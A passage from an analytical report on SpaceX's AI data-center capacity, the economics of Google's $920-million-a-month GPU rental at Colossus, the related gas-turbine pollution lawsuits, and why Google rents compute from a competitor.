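| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 gigawatts | Reported |
| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 gigawatts | Reported |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 gigawatts | Reported |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts | Reported |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 gigawatts | Reported |
| End of 2026 | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | October forecast |
| End of 2027 | 13 gigawatts or more | October forecast |

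The figure overstates how much computing SpaceX can do, mainly because it counts chips as soon as they are installed, including broken ones. A new GPU still needs power, a working network and several rounds of testing before a customer can use it. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that SpaceXAI (a newer name for xAI) was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems "fully online". That suggests SpaceX had chips it couldn't yet run at full power.

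Power is also a poor measure of computing capacity. An H100 uses about three-quarters as much power as a GB200 but does much less than three-quarters of the work, so a gigawatt at Colossus 1 provides less computing than a gigawatt at Colossus II.

The figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out cooling, losses in the power equipment and the building's other electricity use, as capefearadvisors pointed out. If these add 20%, SpaceX's 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute would need about 2 gigawatts of electricity when fully used.

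The forecast for the end of 2026 looks plausible. On the October 20 call, SpaceX said it was installing roughly 200,000 GB300s a month, though some transcripts also give 220,000. capefearadvisors converts this into 0.28 to 0.44 gigawatts a month. Three months at that rate would take SpaceX from 1.7 gigawatts to between 2.5 and 3, the range it forecast. Morales's figure of 660,000 extra GPUs also equals three months of installations at 220,000 a month. These numbers all come from SpaceX, so they show only that its plan is consistent. To meet the forecast, the company has to install chips three or four times as fast as it did in the third quarter, when it added 0.3 gigawatts.

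The target for the end of 2027 is much harder to reach. In August, Musk expected capacity to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. By October he was saying he would be "surprised" by less than 13, and he saw a small chance of more than 20. Growing from 3 gigawatts to 13 in a year means adding more than 0.8 gigawatts a month, about twice the best rate SpaceX has forecast for this autumn.

In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, say they think it is possible. They count 3.6 gigawatts under construction and more than 9 gigawatts of capacity they can already identify. They estimate that 13 gigawatts is about as much data-center capacity as Google built from 1999 to 2026.

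Their count supports the idea that SpaceX will grow enormously, but it is short of 13, and construction had started on well under half of what they had found. In August, Musk assumed that about a quarter of SpaceX's power projects would be late, which would leave about 15 of a planned 20 gigawatts. He also said that memory for AI hardware was the industry's tightest constraint, with output growing about 20% a year. SpaceX will probably miss the target, perhaps by several gigawatts, but still finish 2027 several times larger than it is now.

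### What 110,000 GPUs need

capefearadvisors uses a range of 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server. For Google's 110,000 GPUs, that comes to between 154 and 220 megawatts. The low end fits the H100s at Colossus 1 and the high end fits the newest chips at Colossus II.

Google's capacity is probably near the high end, at about a fifth of a gigawatt, because it is probably at Colossus II. SpaceX said in August that the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, including Google's, gave access to capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. Bavto (2026) describes Anthropic's access to Colossus 1 as exclusive, which leaves only Colossus II for Google.

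The one piece of evidence against this is Musk's earlier suggestion, which The Next Web noted in June, that he would keep Colossus II for xAI's own work. But the prospectus passage that Willison quoted already listed Anthropic at Colossus II, so Musk had dropped that plan, if it was one, before Google signed. SpaceX could also have shifted some of Anthropic's work between the sites to make room, but this seems unlikely because it would mean moving a customer out of a building it had rented whole.

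If Google's capacity is at Colossus II, it would have GB200s or GB300s in about 1,500 racks, not the H200s assumed in the power estimate that The Edge Singapore carried. Those chips are considerably faster than H200s, so Google would be getting more for its $920 million a month than that estimate implied. The chips probably aren't Vera Rubins, because SpaceX was still installing GB300s in October.

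SpaceX didn't need to build a new data center for the deal. Google's cluster takes up about an eighth of the 1.7 gigawatts of capacity SpaceX had at the end of September, and SpaceX added 0.7 gigawatts between April and September alone. Some of Google's GPUs may have been in place when Google signed, and others arrived later. The published terms don't require new chips, so SpaceX could also have handed over machines used for Grok.

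### Whether SpaceX met the September 30 deadline

SpaceX probably delivered all of Google's GPUs by the deadline, or missed it by so little that Google didn't mind.

SpaceX had enough hardware. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors on October 20 that more capacity was coming online in Memphis and Southaven and that "many customers" were asking for compute, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Those statements would have been risky for a listed company to make if Google had been about to withdraw when the grace period ended ten days later.

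By late November, any right Google had to leave over late delivery would have come into force, and press reports still described it as a customer paying the full fee. Those reports are weaker evidence of on-time delivery than they seem. Kowalski, for example, took the $920 million from SpaceX's June filing, which gives the agreed price, not what Google paid in November. Musk's statement that Google wants to rent more is somewhat better evidence. Google could want more compute even after a late delivery, but it would be less likely to rent it from the same supplier.

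The main reason for doubt is Johnsen's remark on August 4 that the Google and Anthropic deals "start to ramp either later this quarter or in October". According to SpaceX's June filing, Google's capacity would arrive in stages from June, and Anthropic was already paying for a lot of compute, so he may have meant that Google's cluster was only just starting.

That would have left SpaceX less than two months. At its third-quarter pace, it would have installed between 100,000 and 140,000 GPUs in that time, and Google would have needed nearly all of them. By early August, SpaceX had also signed $6.7 billion of cloud contracts with other customers for the six months from October, an average of $1.1 billion a month, which is more than Google pays.

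In early October, SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay to work for six weeks in Memphis or Southaven, according to EconoTimes, which cited an internal email that Business Insider had seen. The sites were evidently short of people just after the deadline. But SpaceX was trying to triple its installation rate at the time, which is enough to explain the offer even if nothing was wrong at Google's cluster.

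SpaceX could also easily avoid a shortfall by diverting GPUs from Grok for a few weeks until new ones arrived. With $920 million a month at stake, it had a strong reason to do so.

### The gas turbines

A gas turbine works like a jet engine that drives a generator. Small ones fit on trailers, and a company can have them running within weeks, while a large new connection to the grid often takes years. The turbines' exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

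xAI started using them at Colossus 1 in 2024. Local environmental groups counted as many as 35 there before the county health department issued a permit, in July 2025, for 15. For Colossus II, xAI put most of its turbines on the Mississippi side of the state line. Mississippi's regulator treated turbines on trailers as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven, but by then xAI had been running temporary ones for months.

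The NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued over the temporary turbines under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. It argues that the turbines are a power plant even though they are on wheels, and that xAI needed a permit before switching them on.

xAI appears to have understated the number of its gas turbines. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that emails from regulators showed the company had installed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus II, about twice as many as it had acknowledged. About 94% of the people living within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black, which helps explain why the NAACP took up the case. In November, Loynds (2026) still reported more generators than the company had acknowledged, in *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem*.

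Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged pollution at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant of this kind generally needs a permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. It counts as a major source of toxic pollution at 10 tons a year of a single substance such as formaldehyde. The court hasn't tested the NAACP's figures, but the plant would exceed the 250-ton limit even if its nitrogen oxide emissions were several times lower than alleged.

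People in Southaven also complain about the noise. In June, residents filed a proposed class action saying that the power plant had lowered their home values and spoiled their suburb's "small-town charm", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. In July, Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reported that xAI and SpaceX had asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they said rest on "flawed legal theories".

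xAI has fought the pollution case in court while promising to remove the turbines eventually. *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company said at the end of July that removing all the unpermitted turbines would take a year. That would keep some of them running until the middle of 2027. The company presumably needs the time to get its permanent power plant working.

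xAI also asked the judge to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over gas turbines in Mississippi, and the judge refused around the end of October. According to Tom's Hardware, the judge didn't accept that the turbines were exempt from the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) quoted a reaction that courts had "repeatedly rejected attempts by xAI and the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice), so the federal government seems to have taken the company's side.

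The ruling lets the case continue. It doesn't order xAI to switch anything off or decide how much harm the turbines have done.

### Whether the dispute could interrupt Google's supply

Fines alone probably won't make SpaceX turn off the turbines. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of a little over $120,000 a day for each violation. If a judge treated each of the 59 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, which courts rarely do, SpaceX would owe about $7 million a day. Google's fee alone brings in about $31 million a day.

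An order to shut down the turbines would be much more serious, because Colossus II might not have enough other power to run everything. Google's cluster needs about 240 megawatts, including cooling. But SpaceX would choose what to turn off, and it could stop some of Grok's training before cutting power to a paying customer. The site would have to lose a very large share of its power before Google's cluster was affected.

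Judges are also reluctant to shut down a big operation immediately when its owner has a schedule for fixing the problem. A judge would more likely set a deadline for removing the turbines, perhaps a little earlier than the company's own. SpaceX could meet such a deadline without cutting anyone's service if the permanent plant opens on time, but if the plant is late, the company might have to slow the installation of new chips in the first half of 2027.

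The dispute is a bigger problem for SpaceX's expansion, and therefore for any extra compute Google wants. SpaceX needs several times its current generating capacity to reach 13 gigawatts, and this ruling makes it riskier to start turbines before applying for permits. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* described in September how dozens of temporary turbines had turned the company's growth into a fight over permits and pollution. When an analyst asked Musk in August how confident he was about "permitting, chips and turbines" for 2027, he talked at length about power equipment and chips but didn't mention permits.

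## What $920 million a month buys, and what it costs SpaceX to supply

Google pays SpaceX about $11.46 an hour for each GPU, more than twice Anthropic's June price and far above what big customers pay under long contracts. SpaceX's own cost is probably $2 to $3 an hour. If Google stays, the cluster should pay for itself in about eight months.

### The price of one GPU

The $920 million monthly fee for 110,000 GPUs works out to $8,364 per GPU, or $11.46 per GPU-hour in an average month of 730 hours. Because the fee is flat, Google would pay about $16 for each hour a GPU was in use if the chips were busy 70% of the time.

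Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's June terms at $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs. That is about $3,846 per GPU per month, or $5.27 an hour.

Anthropic's price per GPU depends on how many GPUs its $1.25 billion fee covers. SpaceX's filings attach the fee to capacity at both Colossus sites, so 325,000 is the better number. TensorFeed, a small technology site, describes the fee as rent for Colossus 1 alone, which has about 220,000 GPUs. On that count, Anthropic paid $7.78 per GPU-hour, and Google's price is 47% higher instead of 117% higher.

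Anthropic's much larger October contract has no published GPU count. Its $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 806,000 at Anthropic's June price. Anthropic may therefore be paying much more per chip now than it did in June.

### Why Google pays more than Anthropic

Newer chips could explain most of the gap. About 220,000 of Anthropic's GPUs were at Colossus 1, mostly H100s and H200s. Google probably has GB200s or GB300s, which do several times as much work.

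If Anthropic paid Google's rate for its 105,000 newer GPUs at Colossus II, they would account for $878 million of its monthly fee. That would leave $372 million for the older chips at Colossus 1, or $2.32 an hour each. Smaller providers were renting out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in late 2025, so that price is plausible. If the older chips were instead worth $3 an hour, Anthropic would have been paying about $10 an hour for each newer one, and Google's premium would shrink to around 14%. SpaceX hasn't published any such split, so this only shows that both contracts could be based on the same prices.

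SpaceX also had little reason to hold out for a high price at Colossus 1. Saleem, writing on the hardware site Wccftech, said xAI was barely using its computing capacity and called Colossus 1's mix of GPUs messy. Mixing GPUs slows training because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones each time they exchange results. It matters much less for inference, which is what Anthropic mainly wanted.

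Nvidia sells the GB300 as a module with one ordinary processor and two GPUs, but SpaceX's disclosure refers to GPUs, and its other figures only make sense if it counts them singly. Installing 200,000 two-GPU modules a month, for example, would add about 0.7 gigawatts, far more than the company has forecast for this autumn. If "110,000" meant modules, Google would have 220,000 GPUs at $5.73 an hour each, close to Anthropic's price.

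Google pays about $4,500 more per GPU per month than Anthropic did, which adds up to $16 billion over the full contract. The processors and memory that come with Google's GPUs can't account for much of that difference, because $16 billion would buy Google's whole cluster twice, and Anthropic's GPUs also need processors and memory.

The two deals were signed only about a month apart, so rents are unlikely to have doubled between them, though the market may have tightened. SpaceX may have learned from the first deal that it could charge more.

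If SpaceX delivers late, Google can end the deal or pay for fewer chips. This right probably added little to the price, because a supplier that expects to deliver on time can offer it cheaply.

### How the price compares with other rentals

The best price comparisons for renting 110,000 of the newest GPUs at once are list prices and a few large contracts. Public indexes mostly track much smaller rentals, and none includes a price for one like this.

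| Rental | Likely or stated chip | Price per GPU-hour | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google from SpaceX | GB200 or GB300 | $11.46 | 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| CoreWeave list price, 2025 | GB200 | $10.50 | On demand |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, June terms | Mostly H100 and H200, some GB200 | $5.27 | 90 days' notice |
| Amazon, January 2026 | H200 | About $5 | Reserved blocks of up to six months |
| Microsoft from IREN, November 2025 | GB300 | Roughly $2 to $3 | Five years, 20% paid in advance |

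CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Its list price is for customers who want a few machines without a long commitment, and large customers normally get big discounts. Google is renting 110,000 GPUs and paying slightly more than the list price.

Prices have risen since some of these were set. Amazon raised its price for reserved H200s by about 15% in January 2026, which was unusual because cloud prices tend to fall. CoreWeave's 2025 price is therefore probably lower than the market price Google faced in June.

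The Microsoft contract is the most useful comparison because the hardware and scale are similar. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, agreed to supply Microsoft with GB300s in Texas, using about 200 megawatts, for $9.7 billion over five years. At 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, 200 megawatts would run about 110,000 GPUs, and Microsoft would be paying about $2 per GPU per hour. If other equipment uses a third of the power, the price is closer to $3.

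Comparing prices per megawatt avoids the problem of counting GPUs. Google pays about $56 million a year for each megawatt of chips, and Anthropic's June terms come to about $31 million. Microsoft pays IREN just under $10 million. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reported in 2025 as $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, comes to about $13 million.

Google pays four to six times as much per megawatt as Microsoft and OpenAI do. It is probably paying a large part of the difference for the ability to leave. Microsoft's $9.7 billion easily covers the $5.8 billion that IREN agreed to pay Dell for the GPUs and related equipment. Google's firm commitment of about $5.5 billion would not quite cover a similar order, so SpaceX takes the risk that Google leaves early. Google also got its chips within months, when it says it needed them.

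Even so, a premium this large is hard to explain by risk alone. Google's fees for the first 11 months come to more than Microsoft will pay IREN in five years. Unless the contract includes something valuable that SpaceX didn't disclose, Google must have needed the computing capacity urgently.

### What the cluster costs to build

SpaceX hasn't published the cost of Google's cluster, but there are two ways to estimate it.

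One way to estimate SpaceX's cost is to divide its total AI spending by its total capacity. Capital expenditure in the AI segment was $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SpaceX. That is $26.1 billion for a fleet of about 1.0 gigawatt, or $26 million per megawatt. capefearadvisors used about $20 billion for the same gigawatt, but that figure leaves out 2024, when xAI built the first Colossus.

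SiliconANGLE reports that the segment spent $15.8 billion in the second quarter. Including that quarter raises the average to $30 million per megawatt. At those rates, the roughly 200 megawatts for Google's GPUs would cost between $5.2 billion and $5.9 billion.

These averages are rough. Some of the money went into unfinished sites, which makes the cost look too high. On the other hand, SpaceX as a whole still owed $7.1 billion for property and equipment at the end of 2025, which could make the cost look too low. SpaceX received about $1.2 billion more in "product rebates" in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The filing doesn't identify the suppliers, but if any of the rebates were for GPUs, SpaceX pays less for its chips than the capital expenditure suggests.

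The other method is to add up the parts. IREN's order from Dell works out at about $52,000 per GPU, including the servers, if its site holds 110,000 GPUs. Memory has become scarcer since then, so $55,000 per GPU is a reasonable assumption for SpaceX, or $6.05 billion for the cluster. That excludes the building and the power supply.

SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated March 30 and given to regulators and investors' advisers, put the cost of building construction at $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II, which the draft called MACROHARD. It compared this with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. By June 1, the prospectus said only that the cost was "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

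SpaceX didn't explain the change. It may not have wanted customers to see its costs while negotiating rents with them. As with its construction times, SpaceX was comparing a converted building with new ones. It also didn't specify in the draft whether the $2.7 million included generating equipment.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* used the figure to argue that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's AI infrastructure spending in under a month. That can't be right, because construction is a small part of the spending. The chips cost around ten times as much per megawatt as the building. The calculation also applies a Colossus II cost to a customer whose GPUs were mostly at Colossus 1.

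At $2.7 million per megawatt, the building space for Google's cluster would cost about $535 million. At the industry benchmark, it would cost $2.4 billion. SpaceX's cheaper construction would therefore save it around $1.9 billion, or about two months of Google's rent.

Power is the least certain cost. At an assumed $2 million per megawatt for turbines, batteries and connections, the 240 megawatts the cluster needs, including cooling, would cost $480 million. That brings the total to about $7.1 billion, or $64,000 per GPU.

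### How SpaceX paid for its chips

SpaceX has financed a lot of its AI hardware with borrowed money. In 2025 the AI segment raised about $16.1 billion from debt and similar arrangements and repaid about $6.8 billion. The net $9.3 billion equals nearly three-quarters of the segment's capital expenditure that year, though some of the borrowing presumably covered operating losses rather than hardware.

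SpaceX leases at least part of the equipment. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information, describes a $4.5 billion lease deal with Valor Equity for AI equipment such as chips. Valor belongs to Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. SpaceX's balance sheet for the end of 2025 shows about the same amount in debt and finance leases owed to a related party. That amount would be about half of the increase in SpaceX's total debt and finance leases during the year.

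The chips Google rents are probably not part of the Valor deal, because that deal dates from 2025 and SpaceX was installing new GPUs throughout the summer of 2026. But leases and loans of this kind are a problem for a company whose customers can leave on 90 days' notice, because it must keep making the payments after they leave.

The merger with SpaceX made xAI's borrowing much cheaper. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing meant to be replaced by other funding, at an effective interest rate of 4.58%. It used the loan to pay off older debts, including xAI notes at 12.5%. On a $7.1 billion cluster, interest would be $74 million a month at the old rate and $27 million at the new one. The low rate was temporary, because SpaceX had to use the money from its share sale to repay the bridge loan within six months.

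### What the cluster costs to run

The largest monthly cost is depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. SpaceX depreciates servers over five to six years and data-center infrastructure over 20 to 25. The table uses the shorter period for each. The electricity price, the allowance for staff and repairs, and the interest rate are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Per month | Per GPU-hour |
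|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, chips and servers | $6.05 billion over five years | $101 million | $1.26 |
| Depreciation, building and power | About $1 billion over 20 years | $4 million | $0.05 |
| Electricity | 240 megawatts at $80 per megawatt-hour | $14 million | $0.17 |
| Staff, repairs, insurance and other costs | 5% of the hardware price per year | $25 million | $0.31 |
| Interest | 8% on $7.1 billion | $47 million | $0.59 |
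| **Total** | | **$191 million** | **$2.38** |

On these assumptions, SpaceX keeps about $730 million of the $920 million each month before tax.

The depreciation estimate agrees fairly well with SpaceX's accounts. The AI segment's depreciation and amortization was $1.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company ended the quarter with 1.0 gigawatt of capacity. The share of that expense for 200 megawatts would be about $100 million a month.

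Five years may be too long a life to assume for chips that Nvidia replaces with better ones every year or two. If GB300s are worth nothing after three years, depreciation rises by $67 million a month and the total cost rises to about $3.20 an hour, which still leaves SpaceX with a very large margin. Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1's H100s when many were nearly two years old, which is some evidence against such a short life.

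Electricity is a small part of SpaceX's cost. If the price of electricity doubled, the total cost would rise by only 7%. Power does, however, limit how quickly SpaceX can expand.

### How quickly the cluster pays for itself

The payback example below assumes that SpaceX spends $7.1 billion before October 2026 and then $40 million a month on electricity, staff and repairs. It ignores tax, interest and the reduced fee that Google paid over the summer. It also leaves out depreciation, because the full purchase price is already counted.

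For a Google exit in spring 2027, the example assumes that the contract ends on April 1, the chips are idle for two months, and other customers then rent all of them at $3 an hour each, about a quarter of Google's price.

| | Google stays to June 2029 | Google leaves on April 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Google | $30.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Rent from later customers | None | $6.0 billion |
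| Running costs | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Cost of the cluster | $7.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Surplus by June 2029 | About $22 billion | About $3 billion |
| Date the cluster has paid for itself | June 2027 | March 2028 |

SpaceX makes money in both cases, but about seven times as much if Google stays. Interest at 8% would reduce either surplus by less than $0.4 billion, because Google's payments cover most of the cost quickly.

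After an early exit, SpaceX would recover its money by June 2029 if it could rent out the chips for at least $1.45 an hour each. That seems likely unless there is a glut of GPUs. If a quarter of the chips went unrented, SpaceX would need about $1.95 an hour for each of the rest.

SpaceX's result depends most on how long Google stays. Each extra month brings SpaceX about $680 million more than it would earn by renting the same chips to someone else at $3 an hour. A 20% error in the price of the chips changes the result by $1.2 billion, less than two months of that difference. Paying the industry's usual construction cost would lower the result by $1.9 billion, less than three months' worth. Each additional dollar per hour in the later rental price adds $2 billion over the 25 months.

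The example also counts the whole cluster as a cost of the Google deal, which may overstate what the deal costs SpaceX. If SpaceX had already bought some of the chips for Grok, it would have spent that money anyway, and even six months of Google's rent would be mostly gain. SpaceX would still give up whatever xAI could have done with 110,000 GPUs in the meantime, which is much harder to price.

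## Why Google rents from a competitor

Google most likely rents SpaceX's chips because it ran short of working computers in 2026 and couldn't add its own fast enough. Google also owns about 5% of SpaceX, which may have made it less careful about the price.

The shortage is surprising because Google designs its own chips and, by some estimates, owns more AI compute than anyone else. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* called the deal "an unusually public admission of demand outstripping supply". In The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), Google said it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise was "even higher than we expected". Alphabet's results since then mostly support this explanation.

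### Why Gemini Enterprise uses so many chips

Gemini Enterprise is Google's platform for businesses that want to use AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use other software along the way. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), who runs Google and Alphabet, described tools for building agents, connecting them to a company's existing systems, and controlling what they do and how much they cost. He said nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) were using the platform. Some may only be trying it out, so that figure is a poor guide to how much computing they need.

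An agent needs far more inference than a chatbot. Suppose an employee asks one to find out why a supplier's invoices don't match its orders. The agent looks up the invoices and reads them, then does the same with the contract and any other relevant records. At each step, the model's input includes everything from the earlier steps. If the agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each of 30 steps adds 2,000 more, the model handles about a million tokens of input in total, compared with perhaps 1,000 for a short chatbot exchange.

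The chips don't have to repeat that work, because they can store their intermediate results for text the model has already processed. This leaves about 65,000 new tokens to process, still 65 times as many as in the chatbot exchange. The stored results also take up memory until the task is finished. People usually ask a chatbot one question at a time, but they can leave several agents running at once.

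### How short of capacity Google is

Demand for Google's models and cloud services rose quickly in 2026. The third-quarter figures below come from 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Alphabet's October earnings call.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud backlog | Over $460 billion | $514 billion | $561 billion |
| Tokens per minute through Google's model APIs | 16 billion | 22 billion | Nearly 32 billion |
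| Alphabet's forecast of its 2026 capital expenditure | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |

The APIs are the connections through which other companies' software uses Google's models, and traffic through them doubled in six months.

The backlog is work that customers have contracted for but Google hasn't yet delivered. It nearly doubled in the first quarter, shortly before the SpaceX deal. But it's an imperfect measure of the shortage, because some of those contracts, probably including a very large one with Anthropic, don't start until 2027.

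Google expects to turn just over 55% of the backlog into revenue within 24 months, or about $13 billion a month. Its cloud revenue in the third quarter was a little over $10 billion a month. Google therefore has to deliver about a quarter more than it does now just to meet the contracts it has already signed. Pichai said in July that existing customers were also using over 50% more than they had committed to.

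Alphabet's executives have said that the company is short of capacity. Pichai told investors in July that "we continue to be supply constrained", and called it "a sign of momentum". Executives may overstate this kind of shortage, because it implies that customers want more than the company can sell. But Alphabet has also accepted lower profits to relieve the shortage. On the same call, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would use more third-party capacity in the third quarter as "a bridging strategy", which would cause "modest margin pressure". In October it said it would use still more in the fourth quarter.

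The word "modest" suggests that Alphabet expects customers to pay for most of what it rents. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 36%. SpaceX's full fee is $2.76 billion a quarter. If Google earned nothing from the chips, the fee would cut that margin to about 27%. If it earned just enough to cover the fee, the margin would be about 33%, which fits "modest" much better. (This ignores the reduced fee that Google was already paying in the third quarter.)

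Google's priorities also affect who runs short of compute. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the July call, reports that Google gives compute first to developing its most advanced models, and then to Search, YouTube and its main cloud products. Google had just started training Gemini 4 in what Pichai called its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". It could have served more Gemini Enterprise customers on its own machines by training Gemini 4 more slowly. Renting from SpaceX let it avoid that choice, so the deal probably helps Google's research as well as its cloud customers.

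### Why Google can't simply build faster

Alphabet has plenty of money, with $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company raised $84.8 billion by selling shares that month. Its capital expenditure reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. That was more than its operations brought in, so its free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) was minus $9.1 billion. A $5.2 billion European Commission fine and the cost of stocking up on TPUs for customers lowered that figure.

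But new data centers take time, partly because builders have to wait for grid connections or turbines. A data center that Google started on the day it signed with SpaceX would open in mid-2028, based on the industry benchmark of two years.

Chips are scarce too. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Both need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. A new chip or memory factory takes years to build, so Google may get a larger share of this year's output by offering more money, but it can't increase the total much.

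Musk said in August that the main constraint was memory. In November he said it was electricity, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026), and argued that SpaceX's own power generation would let it expand faster. He has a commercial reason to stress electricity, but both shortages are real, and a data center can't open without both power and chips.

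Alphabet's July forecast is good evidence that the company was limited more by supply than by its budget. It raised its planned spending for 2026 by $15 billion, mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner than expected. Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), but most of that can't help Google's customers this winter.

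Google would have had trouble renting this much capacity elsewhere. In August, two months after Google signed, CoreWeave told investors on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" and that prices for the newest Nvidia chips were at new highs. SpaceX could supply 110,000 GPUs within months, which very few other companies could have done at any price.

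### Why Google's own chips don't fill the gap

Google's own chips, TPUs, depend on the same factories and memory as Nvidia's, so designing them doesn't let Google avoid the shortage. Google has also promised many TPUs to other companies. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million. Anthropic's later deal with Google and Broadcom is for about 5 gigawatts from 2027, roughly 25 times the power of the chips Google rents from SpaceX.

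Google also sells complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centers. It delivered the first ones in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from existing orders in 2027. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in October that all of the company's TPU inventory was committed to signed contracts, NetEase reported. Google therefore can't use those chips itself without letting customers down.

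A shortage of powered buildings could explain why Google sells its own scarce chips while renting someone else's. A customer who buys a TPU system also provides the building and the electricity, so if Google is shorter of powered buildings than of TPUs, the sale takes away little capacity that Google could have used. SpaceX provides chips that are already installed and running. Google hasn't given this explanation.

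Some of Google's cloud customers also need Nvidia chips in particular, because they wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Common programming tools are less help with code hand-tuned for Nvidia's hardware, and customers with a lot of it may not think rewriting it is worth the trouble.

Google said it wanted SpaceX's chips for Gemini Enterprise. Because it developed Gemini mainly on its own TPUs, it has to adapt Gemini to different hardware. Google probably did much of that work before the deal, since it began offering Gemini on Nvidia machines in 2025 to customers who wanted it in their own data centers.

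### Google's stake in SpaceX

Google has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2015, when it and the fund manager Fidelity invested a combined $1 billion. SpaceX disclosed that Google owned 6.11% at the end of 2025. The merger with xAI diluted that stake to roughly 5%, according to Bloomberg's calculations published in The Straits Times.

SpaceX was seeking a valuation of about $1.75 trillion in its listing, which would make a 5% stake worth $87.5 billion. The Next Web estimated that the stake would be worth more than $100 billion, but it may have used the older figure of 6.11%, which would give about $107 billion.

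Google signed the contract a week before SpaceX's shares began trading, so it may have been trying to help the listing. Its stake in SpaceX makes this more plausible. Google has firmly committed to spending about $5.5 billion, and its stake would gain that much on paper if the contract raised SpaceX's value by $110 billion, or about 6%.

Google also gets to use the chips, so a gain on its stake only has to offset the extra it pays for them. If Google could have rented similar chips for $3 an hour each on a long contract, it is paying SpaceX about $680 million a month extra, or $4.1 billion over six months. A rise of less than 5% in SpaceX's value would add that much to Google's stake.

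I doubt this was the main reason, because Google would have been spending cash on a paper gain it couldn't count on.

It would also have had little need to keep describing a shortage after the listing, but Alphabet described one to its investors in July and October.

The stake's value also moves too much for Google to see the contract's effect on it. *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the stake produced a huge paper profit in the second quarter. Gerut reported that Alphabet had an $8.7 billion paper loss on its equity investments in the third quarter, which the analyst Luke Lango attributed to SpaceX. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1% change in SpaceX's share price changes the value of Google's stake by $875 million, nearly a month's rent.

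The stake may still have made Google easier to negotiate with. In May the two companies were also discussing having SpaceX launch test hardware for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for data centers in orbit, although Google was considering other launch companies too.

Google's shares in SpaceX give it little power over the company, so it couldn't use them to demand chips or a lower price. SpaceX told investors that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes through a class of shares with ten votes each.

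### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, companies invest in and buy from each other, so the same money can appear as an investment in one set of accounts and as revenue in another. In the most worrying version, a chipmaker invests in a start-up, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales that it funded itself.

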